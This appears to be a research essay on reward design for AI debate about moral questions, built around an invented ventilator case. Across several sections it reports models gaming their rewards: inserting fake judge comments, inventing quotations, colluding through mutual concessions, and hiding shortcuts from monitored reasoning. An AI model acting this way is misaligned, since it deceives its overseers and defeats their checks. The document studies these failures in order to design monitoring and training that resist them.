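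People don't always imitate the other side convincingly. In a 1972 study that Econlib describes, hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements of the hawkish view written by doves as too extreme, and 11 of 40 written by fellow hawks. But if most people can pass with 100 words, capable models will probably pass too, and the test won't separate good statements from mediocre ones. Longer texts and live questions might make the test harder.

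Language models could also pass by imitating a stereotype. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a persona in an ordinary Turing test, people judged it to be human more often than they did real humans, according to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The paper attributes this to judges comparing each participant with their own idea of how humans behave. Similarly, A could write what judges expect an opponent of taking the ventilator to write. To discourage this, the developer could stop increasing the reward once A does as well as people who really hold the view.

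The test also measures how typical an argument is, rather than how strong. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that someone might give, not for good ones. A might therefore pass by arguing eloquently that doctors must never withdraw treatment from anyone, since some people hold that view. But that argument is much easier to attack than B's point about the lack of warning, so B should choose which of its arguments A has to restate.

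The developer can measure the strength of A's version of B's speech by giving it to one group of judges and B's own speech to another. Suppose B's speech lowers the average credence in yes from 0.40 to 0.25, and A's version lowers it only to 0.36. A has reproduced about a quarter of the effect. This test would also reward A for copying B's tricks, so the developer should combine it with the check on whether people who really hold B's view accept A's version.

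### How Ethics Bowl judges score responsiveness

In an Ethics Bowl, teams of students discuss moral cases in front of judges. Under the National High School Ethics Bowl's *Match Scoring Criteria* (2025), a team can earn 60 points. The opening presentation is worth 15, including five for considering opposing views. Another 40 are for commenting on the other team's presentation and responding to comments and judges' questions. The last five are for respectful dialogue, and a combative team gets only one of them.

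Judges give no points for reaching a particular conclusion. The National Bioethics Bowl's *2025 Timing and Scoring Guide* (2025) also warns judges not to fill in missing steps for a team they agree with. APPE's *Guide to Scoring* (2026), which judges use in the intercollegiate competition, asks teams to mention opposing views and appreciate their merits. Teams don't have to disagree with each other or answer every point, but judges check whether they addressed the most pressing ones.

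A developer could use the high school competition's ten-point scale for responses in the ventilator debate. If B raises the lack of warning and A replies that hospitals face hard choices, A has ignored the point and might get a 3. If A admits that the hospital broke a reasonable expectation, then explains why saving a life matters more, it might get a 9. It could also get a 9 without conceding anything, by arguing well that patients in intensive care should expect doctors to review their treatment.

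This seems better than rewarding each concession, because A has no reason to concede more than the argument requires. But the scoring guides are instructions to judges, and don't show that judges follow them or that students reach better moral views. AI debaters trained on these scores might also learn to call every objection "powerful" and then ignore it. The developer could test for this by removing the compliments from some transcripts and checking whether A's score falls.

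### Two debaters who concede to each other

If the developer adds a reward for concessions without deducting it from the other debater's reward, the debate is no longer zero-sum, and both debaters can gain by cooperating. Suppose A makes a concession that lowers the judge's credence in yes by 0.10, and B makes one that raises it by 0.10. The judge's credence still ends at 0.70, but each debater has received an extra 0.12 in reward. Under self-play, the two copies could learn to do this without communicating.

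The developer can prevent this by taking each debater's bonus from its opponent. If both concede, the bonuses cancel. If only A makes an honest concession, A gains 0.02 and B loses 0.02. But a flat bonus would still give both debaters a reason to make trivial admissions, so the developer would need to combine this rule with the refund or the Ethics Bowl scale.

### When one side has little to concede

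Some debates are lopsided. If the question is whether hospitals should give priority to members of one religion, the side arguing that they shouldn't may have almost nothing to concede. Rewarding each concession would encourage that side to invent weaknesses in its own case, and the judge might conclude that the question is closer than it is.

This is a good reason not to reward debaters for the number of concessions they make, but it doesn't rule out scoring how well they respond. Suppose B makes five claims, two of them correct, and A earns one point for each correct claim it concedes and one for each incorrect claim it contests. A would score 5 by conceding the two correct claims and contesting the rest, but only 2 by conceding everything. If all of B's claims were wrong, A could score 5 without conceding anything.

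Someone has to decide which of B's points are correct, and on moral points that decision could reintroduce the developer's own views. The developer could score only the factual and logical points, along with any moral points that most of A's supporters accept. That would often exclude the central point of the disagreement.

When a debate is lopsided, judges can more easily require fair statements of the other side than concessions, because a debater can describe a view accurately without finding anything right in it. For example, a debater who opposes religious priority at a hospital could explain why its founders might feel they owe more to members of their own congregation, and still reject every part of that argument.

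## Rewarding debaters for finding the point the disagreement turns on

Debaters can concede points and restate each other's views fairly, yet spend most of their words on matters that wouldn't change the judge's answer. A developer could reward a debater for finding a crux, which is a claim that, once settled, would change someone's view on the main question. In the ventilator case, a likely crux is whether withdrawing a treatment differs morally from withholding it. Many people would give the last free machine to the patient with the better chances. If they came to think that taking a machine back is morally no different from withholding it, they would probably say the hospital may do it.

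The reward is meant to measure how much a debate helps judges see what their own answer depends on, so nobody has to know the right answer to apply it.

### Double crux

The idea comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In its "double crux" method, two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, where whoever turned out to be wrong about the second would change their mind about the first. Suppose they disagree about school uniforms, and one thinks uniforms make class differences less visible while the other thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on uniforms after being proved wrong about this effect, they can stop arguing about uniforms in general and look for evidence of it. If the second claim is also hard to settle, they repeat the search from there until they reach a claim they can research.

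CFAR contrasts this with ordinary argument, in which people hide what their own view depends on and guess what their opponent's depends on. Someone may spend ten minutes proving a point that could never have changed the other person's mind. AI debaters have the same incentives when they are rewarded for winning the verdict. A debater with an assigned side also can't give up its position, so the cruxes worth finding are the points that would change the judge's mind.

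Some cruxes are factual. Hardly anyone would take a machine from a patient if another hospital could lend one within the hour, and a phone call would settle whether it could. Whether withdrawing treatment differs from withholding it is a moral crux, which nobody can settle with a phone call, though it may have factual parts. One judge may think withdrawal is worse because patients would stop trusting hospitals, and researchers could study whether they would. Another may think it is worse even if no other patient ever heard about it, and then the search for deeper cruxes ends at a moral claim.

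CFAR's method suits factual cruxes better. CFAR asks people to be confident that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, and advises them to talk about what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. But CFAR also counts finding a crux as progress before anyone settles it, because both people now agree on what the answer depends on. They may still fail to settle it. *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017) describes a conversation in which two people agreed that their crux was whether a community's projects for improving people's thinking were making progress, and went on disagreeing about it.

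### Putting a number on a crux

Suppose the judge thinks it 50% likely that withdrawing treatment differs morally from withholding it. Their credence in yes would be 0.25 if they differ and 0.85 if they don't, so it is now 0.55. By the judge's own estimate, the expected Brier penalty for saying 0.55 is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Settling the point would lower the expected penalty by 0.09, to the average of 0.25 × 0.75 and 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1575.

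This is a measure of the value of information, which is how much someone expects to gain by learning the answer to a question. If *q* is the chance that a claim is true, and the judge's credence in yes would be *a* if it is true and *b* if it is false, its value is

*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)².

| Claim | Chance that it is true | Credence in yes if true | Credence in yes if false | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
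| Withdrawing differs morally from withholding | 50% | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| The first patient's survival estimate is out of date | 20% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Another hospital can lend a machine | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0225 |
| The hospital ordered too few machines last year | 50% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.0004 |

The loan would practically decide the case if it were available, but learning that it isn't would move the judge only from 0.55 to 0.60. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* calls this a monodirectional crux. The loan question is still worth far more than the side issue about last year's order.

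Each debater could nominate one claim, and the developer could reward each debater with the value of its own claim minus the value of the other's. If A nominates the moral crux and B nominates the survival estimate, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.05. This gives a debater some reason to raise the central point even if it expects to do badly on it.

But the judge supplies these numbers, so a debater can influence them. If A insists that everything depends on withdrawal, the judge may report 0.15 and 0.95 instead of 0.25 and 0.85, which raises the value from 0.09 to 0.16. The developer could collect the numbers from other judges who see a list of claims without knowing who nominated them. That would prevent this inflation, but it would undervalue a claim whose importance only becomes clear through argument.

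A follow-up debate on the crux gives the judge another check. Suppose it leaves them 90% sure that withdrawing doesn't differ from withholding. Based on their earlier numbers, their credence in yes should now be 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.79. If they say 0.60, either the point mattered less than they thought or the second debate changed their mind about something else.

### How much real cruxes explain

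The Forecasting Research Institute has measured cruxes in disagreements about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It began with a tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

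For a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical worried participant worked for 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were giving the risk more attention, so even the fall wasn't all due to argument.

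The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether evaluators would find an AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

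They distinguish "convergent" cruxes like this one, which should bring two people closer to agreement, from "divergent" ones, which should move them further apart. A ventilator debate could easily turn up a divergent crux. Suppose the first patient is a nurse who caught the illness at work. One judge thinks the hospital owes her the ventilator and moves from 0.55 to 0.35. Another thinks her job is irrelevant and stays at 0.55. The fact is valuable to the first judge, but it creates a disagreement that wasn't there before.

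The institute also tested a way of finding better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025).

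Both studies used a logarithmic score, and expressed a question's value as a percentage of what a person would gain by learning the answer to the main question itself. The invented ventilator example can go on the same scale:

| Point to settle | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| Ventilator: whether withdrawing differs from withholding | 28% |
| Ventilator: whether the hospital ordered too few machines | 0.1% |
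| AI risk: best question from the interviews | 6.3% |
| AI risk: best question from the forecasting websites | 0.3% |

The ventilator crux is therefore much more decisive than any that McCaslin and colleagues found. This comparison may understate how decisive real cruxes are, because events over a few years provide limited evidence about the rest of the century. There were also very few forecasters. Still, a developer should expect most points that debaters nominate to be worth much less than 0.09.

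The interviews give some reason to ask judges, before a debate, what would change their minds. A topic's popularity is a poor guide to this. Rosenberg and colleagues found that much-discussed questions, such as AI's effect on economic growth in the next few years, were surprisingly weak cruxes.

### Paying for what the judge learns

The value of a crux is an estimate of how much the judge would learn if someone settled it. A developer could instead reward debaters for how much the judge has learned by the end of the debate.

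One way to score debaters is to quiz the judge on the facts of the case before and after the debate. This works against debaters who mislead, but a debater would score well by listing facts that are easy to remember. AI systems already seem to persuade people largely by supplying a lot of information.

Another measure is to ask the judge to explain both sides afterwards and have people who hold each view mark the explanations. A debater that made its opponent's view look foolish would then lose reward. But people can understand a view without moving towards it. In the AI risk study, each group could summarise the other's arguments well but still disagreed strongly. A developer who adopts this measure must accept that judges may understand the ventilator dispute better and be no closer to a verdict. Both debaters would also need to teach the judge, which gives them a reason to prefer slogans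 that the judge can repeat.

The developer could also reward a model for moving the judge's view in an unexpected direction. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what the judge will think at the end. A second model, the adversary, then tries to move the judge's view as far as possible from that prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.55, and the adversary points out that the first patient had no warning that the hospital might take the machine back. If the judge's view falls to 0.45, the adversary gains 0.10, and the predictor learns to allow for that argument. Ideally, training ends when the adversary can no longer move the judge away from the prediction.

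The adversary has no assigned side, so it can be rewarded for a trick that moves the judge to 0.80 and then, once the predictor expects 0.80, rewarded again for exposing the trick. Only tricks that survive exposure should affect the final prediction. Market making is therefore rather like a practical version of ideal reflection, and it has a similar weakness. If the judge's moral view depends on which argument comes first, the predictions may settle in different places or never settle.

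*From Competition to Coordination (2025)* applies the idea to language models, which act as traders and update a "market probability" as they add evidence. This probability is supposed to converge on the traders' collective belief about the ground truth. On the ventilator question, the traders could reach a shared belief, but nobody could check whether it was right.

### Narrowing a debate to one step

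Some debates narrow to a single disputed claim, as in the example of summing a long list. A debate can narrow this way only if the opponent can find the faulty part each time a debater breaks its argument down. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument with a flaw its opponent can't find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a protocol that deals with this for some arguments. Suppose A defends a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the relevant papers are sound and support it. A labels each paper as supporting the assumption or not, and says two thirds do.

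If the assumption fails this test, at most half of the papers really support it. A counts two thirds of the papers as support, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely labeled as supporting it. If B picks one of A's supporting papers at random, B has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a mislabeled one, even without knowing which ones are mislabeled. The debate then continues on that paper in the same way, until a person judges one small claim.

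Now suppose A says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single false label would reverse the conclusion, and B might have to check all 50 papers to find it. Under the protocol, A loses for offering an argument this sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues give each breakdown a sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 for the claim about two thirds of the papers and 50 for the claim about 50 of 99. If A's original answer is wrong and the debate goes through *d* rounds of narrowing, B catches A with a probability of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a sensitivity of 4 and two rounds, that is 1 in 16, so over 47 runs B would catch a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. If A is right and can find breakdowns that aren't too sensitive, A can always win by playing honestly. These guarantees hold for each question, whereas an earlier protocol offered them only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that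 no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only for verdicts.

The proof needs several assumptions that a moral argument may not meet:

| Assumption | Statistical question | Ventilator question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees how the parts combine | Go with the majority of papers | A counts lives, while B thinks a duty to one patient can outweigh them |
| Each part has a correct yes-or-no answer | A paper is sound and supportive, or it isn't | There may be no correct answer, or none that anyone can check |
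| The human verdict on each final claim is fixed | Careful readers should mostly agree | People often change their moral judgments within a week |
| A few errors don't reverse the conclusion | Two thirds of the papers agree | The considerations may be closely balanced |

Close moral questions are a problem even if everyone agrees on how to count the considerations. Suppose there are 11 equally important ones. If nine favour yes, four of those would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 9/4, or 2.25. If six favour yes, one mistake reverses it, so the sensitivity is 6. With three rounds of debate, the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer is about 1 in 11 in the first case and 1 in 216 in the second. For the closer question, the developer has to pay for many more runs or set a limit under which an honest debater loses because the question is close.

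An argument that depends on one crux has the opposite problem. B can narrow it easily because B knows which claim to pick. But the judge then has to decide whether withdrawing treatment differs from withholding it, and the proof assumes that the judge's answer is correct.

### How debaters could game the search for a crux

A debater rewarded for every useful point could overwhelm the judge with true but minor facts. If the effects of these facts added up, 225 side issues worth 0.0004 each would receive as much reward as the moral crux. Letting each debater nominate only one claim removes this incentive. The rules could also let the judge interrupt, as CFAR recommends, to say that a point won't affect their answer.

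A debater may also nominate a claim as the crux because it can win on that claim. A could say that the whole case depends on whether the survival figures are accurate, then prove that they are. A judge who accepts this description may move to yes without thinking about withdrawal at all. Rewarding the value of a crux separately from the verdict doesn't prevent this, because A benefits through the verdict. B needs a chance to nominate a different crux before anyone argues about A's.

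Debaters could also gain by raising unfounded doubts. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes "pseudo-cruxes", such as the claim that school uniforms don't eat people. Anyone would change their mind about uniforms if this claim were false, but nobody thinks it is. The formula gives such a claim almost no value, because *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero. A debater can raise the value by making the judge less sure. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 1% chance that someone forged the hospital record, and a forgery would change their credence in yes by 0.50. Settling this is worth about 0.0025. If A raises the suspicion to 20%, it is worth 0.04, and A can then collect the reward for suggesting that somebody check. Using the judge's credences from before the debate would remove most of this gain.

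Cruxes that suit one side's framework are harder to deal with. "Which choice saves more lives?" matters most to someone who already thinks that hospitals should maximise the number of lives saved, even though it sounds neutral. "Did the hospital take on a duty to the first patient?" favours B in the same way. In the AI risk study, the two groups' most informative questions were mostly different, so one group's crux often wouldn't have persuaded the other. A developer could recruit judges who lean each way and reward a claim only if both groups say it would change their answers. But this would favour common ground and leave out some important moral claims that matter only to people who already accept part of a framework.

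Judges may also name a crux unrelated to either side's reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. A debater could nominate "what would most doctors say?" The answer might reasonably change a judge's mind, but the judge would learn little about why withdrawing treatment should matter. The developer can bar debaters from nominating questions about other people's opinions.

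Vague wording lets a debater win on a crux without settling it. B might nominate "taking the machine away is killing" as the crux. When A challenges this, B can say that "killing" only means the patient will die as a result. When A asks why that is wrong, B can switch to the ordinary sense of killing, which suggests an intention to cause death. The developer could ask a separate copy of B, which hasn't seen A's latest challenge, what "killing" means here. If the two copies give different definitions, A can show them to the judge.

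### When no single point decides the question

The main objection to this approach is that a moral disagreement may have no crux. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. People may agree on which side a consideration supports but disagree about how strongly, and what is decisive for one person may matter little to another. Lewis adds that good philosophers seem to do better with other methods. *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* argues instead that most disagreements contain a double crux, even if it is tricky to identify.

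Nobody seems to have counted how often moral disagreements have a crux. The AI risk studies give some support to Lewis's view, since capable people worked for weeks without finding a question that would close more than a small part of the gap. But those questions had to resolve by 2030. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary, also traces the disagreement to deeper differences, such as how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. That might be a crux, but a forecast couldn't settle it. The two ideal ventilator judges disagreed similarly over whether to trust simple principles or strong reactions to cases.

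CFAR acknowledges that someone's view may rest on eight considerations, any five of which would be enough. Smaller combinations are common, according to *A taxonomy of Cruxes*. Scoring claims one at a time undervalues these combinations. Suppose the judge would strongly favour yes only if withdrawing doesn't differ from withholding and the first patient had been warned. Each claim has an independent 50% chance of being true. The judge's credence in yes is 0.85 if both are true and 0.45 otherwise, which again averages 0.55. Settling either claim alone is worth 0.01, but settling both is worth 0.03. The developer should therefore let debaters nominate pairs, perhaps with a small penalty for the extra claim so that they don't nominate everything.

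Some judges will have no valuable pair either. If five considerations each move their credence between 0.50 and 0.60, each has a value of only 0.0025. A debater that says none of the five matters much on its own has described the disagreement correctly, but a reward for the largest crux would encourage it to exaggerate one of them. The developer could ask debaters to forecast the value of the claim they nominate, and penalise forecasts that differ from the figure an independent group of judges supplies. It couldn't reward accurate forecasts alone, because a debater would then nominate something that obviously doesn't matter and forecast zero.

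## Combining the criteria and training debaters on them

No criterion measures everything a developer wants from a moral debate, so a developer will probably combine several. The ventilator case shows how they can conflict:

| Criterion | Result in the ventilator case | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Credence straight after the debate | 0.70 for A, 0.30 for B | A |
| Credence a week later | 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B | A, slightly |
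| Credence after discussion | 0.50 each | Neither |
| Ideal reflection | 0.15 to 0.85 for A, depending on the ideal judge | Either |
| Process endorsement | A gains 0.28 if the judge approves of the waiting mother's story, 0.10 if not | A |
| Argument quality | 0.78 each, or 0.94 for A if the judge already puts saving lives first | Neither, or A |
| Calibration on factual claims | A's penalty is 0.81 for its confident error about the other hospitals | B |
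| Truth serum | 0.47 for A, −0.22 for B | A |
| Conceding that the patient had no warning | A gains 0.02 | A |
| Finding the crux | A's claim is worth 0.09, B's 0.04 | A |

Each row makes its own assumptions, so only the directions are comparable, not the sizes.

A comes out ahead in most rows, but this is weaker support for A than it looks. The immediate credence, the later credence and the endorsement score all depend on the same judge's reaction to the same debate, so anything that misled the judge could affect all three. Other rows conflict. A wins under the truth serum, although 60% of the judges said no. A loses points for calibration because of its false claim about the other hospitals, but the same claim may have helped persuade the judge.

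### Adding the scores together

The simplest way to combine criteria is a weighted sum. The developer puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. A debater can then make up for a poor score on one criterion with a good score on another, and training pushes it to improve whichever score is easiest to raise.

Suppose the developer weights the judge's credence a week later at 0.6, and argument quality and fairness to the other side at 0.2 each. Debater A has 60 words left. It can use them to explain why saving a life outweighs the hospital's commitment to the first patient, or to praise B's points without answering them.

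| Use of the last 60 words | Later credence | Argument quality | Fairness | Gain with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Gain with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why saving a life matters more | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Praise B's points | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

Praise earns more than twice as much as the explanation. Even if the developer halves the weight on fairness, praise still earns slightly more.

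The same thing happens in real training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on maths problems, with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five steps of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as short, well-formatted wrong answers became the norm.

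One of the models averaged 55.9% on three maths benchmarks before training and 37.5% afterwards. When the researchers made accuracy count twice as much as each of the other rewards, it still reached only 45.9%. (The other model, which started at 8.5%, did improve.)

Yuan and colleagues got better results by adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever score was low, unstable or not improving. This raised the first model's accuracy to 60.7%. The method seems less suitable for moral debates because, in self-play, the two debaters' verdict scores always average 0.5. The verdict score would never appear to improve, so the method would tend to keep its weight high however well the debaters argued.

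### Filters and separate judges

A developer can instead use a filter, which a debater has to pass before any other score counts. Suppose A falsely claims that the first patient has no chance of survival. This raises the judge's later credence from 0.55 to 0.80, and an auditor then finds the error. A fixed penalty of 0.20 would leave A with a score of 0.60, which is still 0.05 more than it would have earned by telling the truth, while a filter would leave it with zero.

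In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared weights with a filter. Their models earned one reward for solving a maths problem and another for staying within a length limit. Cutting the weight on length by a quarter or a half made little difference to how often the models exceeded the limit. The researchers then applied a filter, giving the length reward only for correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, a trade-off the researchers intended.

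Their filter worked well because it tested whether the answer was correct, which was the main goal. A filter on a moral debate can catch only checkable failures, such as contradictions and factual errors, so it will seldom decide who wins. It also gives B a strong reason to look for trivial slips, because proving one would reduce A's score to zero. The developer should therefore limit the filter to errors that could affect the verdict.

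One judge could check the facts, another could mark the reasoning and a third could give a credence. A judge who favours taking the ventilator then can't raise both A's marks for reasoning and the credence given to its side. The developer can also see where the scores diverge, which a single overall mark would hide. But the judges may share a weakness. If long speeches impress all three, A can raise every score by writing more.

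Training also usually needs a single number for each speech, so the developer still has to combine the judges' scores. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the timing of this step matters. A common training method totals the scores for each of several attempts at a task, then measures how far each total is from the average, in standard deviations. Suppose two attempts are each given two tests, and the first attempt fails both. The second gets the same training signal, 0.71, whether it passes one test or both.

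The researchers instead standardised the scores separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both. When they trained a small model to use software tools, this method raised its average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

### Why a good test can be a bad reward

A criterion that works well on finished debates can fail once debaters are trained on it. For example, careful debaters may mention the strongest objection to their case more often than careless ones do, so judges could use such mentions to identify careful speeches. But if the developer rewards the mentions, careless debaters will learn to include them too, and the mentions will no longer indicate care.

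Kenton and colleagues measured a decline of this kind on maths problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, and the judge became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time after 30% of training, and almost always after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

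With a critic, the model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which is more important because on a moral question a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

The debaters still behaved badly in some ways. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the solver lost, and late in training it rarely conceded. It sometimes quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

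In another experiment, they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations. When the solver could reply, accuracy rose almost to its level with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

Elasky and colleagues tested how well judges score debates, without using the scores for training. They compared debate with letting the solver argue alone on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. They measured how well judges recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would score poorly. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, it raised this measure by 7 to 16 percentage points. Judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, which would matter in training because each such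 approval rewards a mistake.

In one pairing where debate didn't help, the researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of them, depending on the format. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first objection, and later rebuttals added nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped, but only with the weakened judge. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why only one found a benefit from rebuttals. Even so, a developer shouldn't drop rebuttals from training merely because they don't improve verdicts on finished debates.

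### What carries over to moral questions

Both studies used questions with known answers, but in a moral debate an opponent can still expose factual errors, and training will still reward debaters for exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

It is less clear that being right would help a debater win. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and they suggest this was because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. That makes sense when a judge can follow the mathematics, but if a judge can't tell who is right about the first patient's claim to the ventilator, being right may give a debater no advantage. Kenton and colleagues also warn that on subjective questions, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones.

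Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Nobody can do the first test for moral verdicts, but the second is still possible for the factual claims within a moral argument.

### Penalties that hide the problem

Penalising a model for a trick can teach it to hide the trick. Google found an example while working on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

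Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Language about shortcuts became 61% less common, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

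Penalties in a debate could have the same effect. If judges mark A down for saying that a person of integrity would answer yes, A may stop flattering them or learn to flatter them in ways they don't notice, since either would improve its score.

The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiments reasoned privately before they spoke. A developer could read such reasoning for signs that A plans to mislead the judge, but should not use it to set the reward, because A may then learn to leave those signs out. The developer should likewise use some tests of the judges, such as the jargon test, only for monitoring.

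### Tests that need no moral answer key

A developer can plant known factual errors in moral arguments. In some debates, A would give a false survival figure for the first patient, and in others B would make an error of similar importance. Suppose A scores 0.70 with the true figure, 0.74 if nobody notices the false one and 0.58 if B exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, A can expect

0.74 − 0.16*p*

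from using the false figure. That is more than 0.70 unless B exposes the error at least a quarter of the time, and the developer can count how often B does. As with false accusations of trickery, the developer should also have B object to some correct figures, to see whether judges check what B says.

Swapping the debaters' sides shows how much the verdict depends on who is arguing. Suppose the newest version of a model argues yes, an older version argues no, and the judges favour yes. The versions then swap sides in front of new judges, who favour no, so the newest version has won both times. If the question has a right answer, one of those verdicts is wrong, even if the developer doesn't know which. If swapping sides changes the verdict on 30% of such questions, at least 15% of the verdicts across both rounds are wrong.

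That is only a minimum, because judges whose verdicts never change could be wrong every time. Some verdicts will also change because judges disagree with each other or waver. To allow for this, the developer can show some debates to new judges without swapping the sides, and measure how much more often verdicts change when the sides are swapped. If the difference grows during training, the model is probably getting better at winning for whichever side it is assigned.

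Reversing the speaking order allows the same calculation. If the reversal changes the verdict on 20% of questions, at least 10% of the verdicts across both orders are wrong. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders makes the reward fairer but hides how often they differ, so the developer should record them separately first.

The developer can also compare judges who put saving lives first with judges who put duties to existing patients first. The two groups may reasonably reach different verdicts, but it would be a warning sign if they disagreed about what is in the hospital record.

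The developer can have both groups score the same speeches for argument quality. In the ventilator example, a judge's sympathy for A's premise raised A's mark by 0.16. If two debaters' marks usually differ by only 0.05, the choice of judges affects the reward more than the debaters' reasoning does. A small gap between the groups' marks would be reassuring, but both groups could still share a bias, such as a preference for confident speakers.

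The developer has to repeat these tests on new debates as training continues, because debaters may find weaknesses in the judges that weren't apparent at the start. If judges and opponents begin to miss more of the planted errors, the developer has a reason to stop training, even though nobody can tell whether the moral verdicts have become worse.
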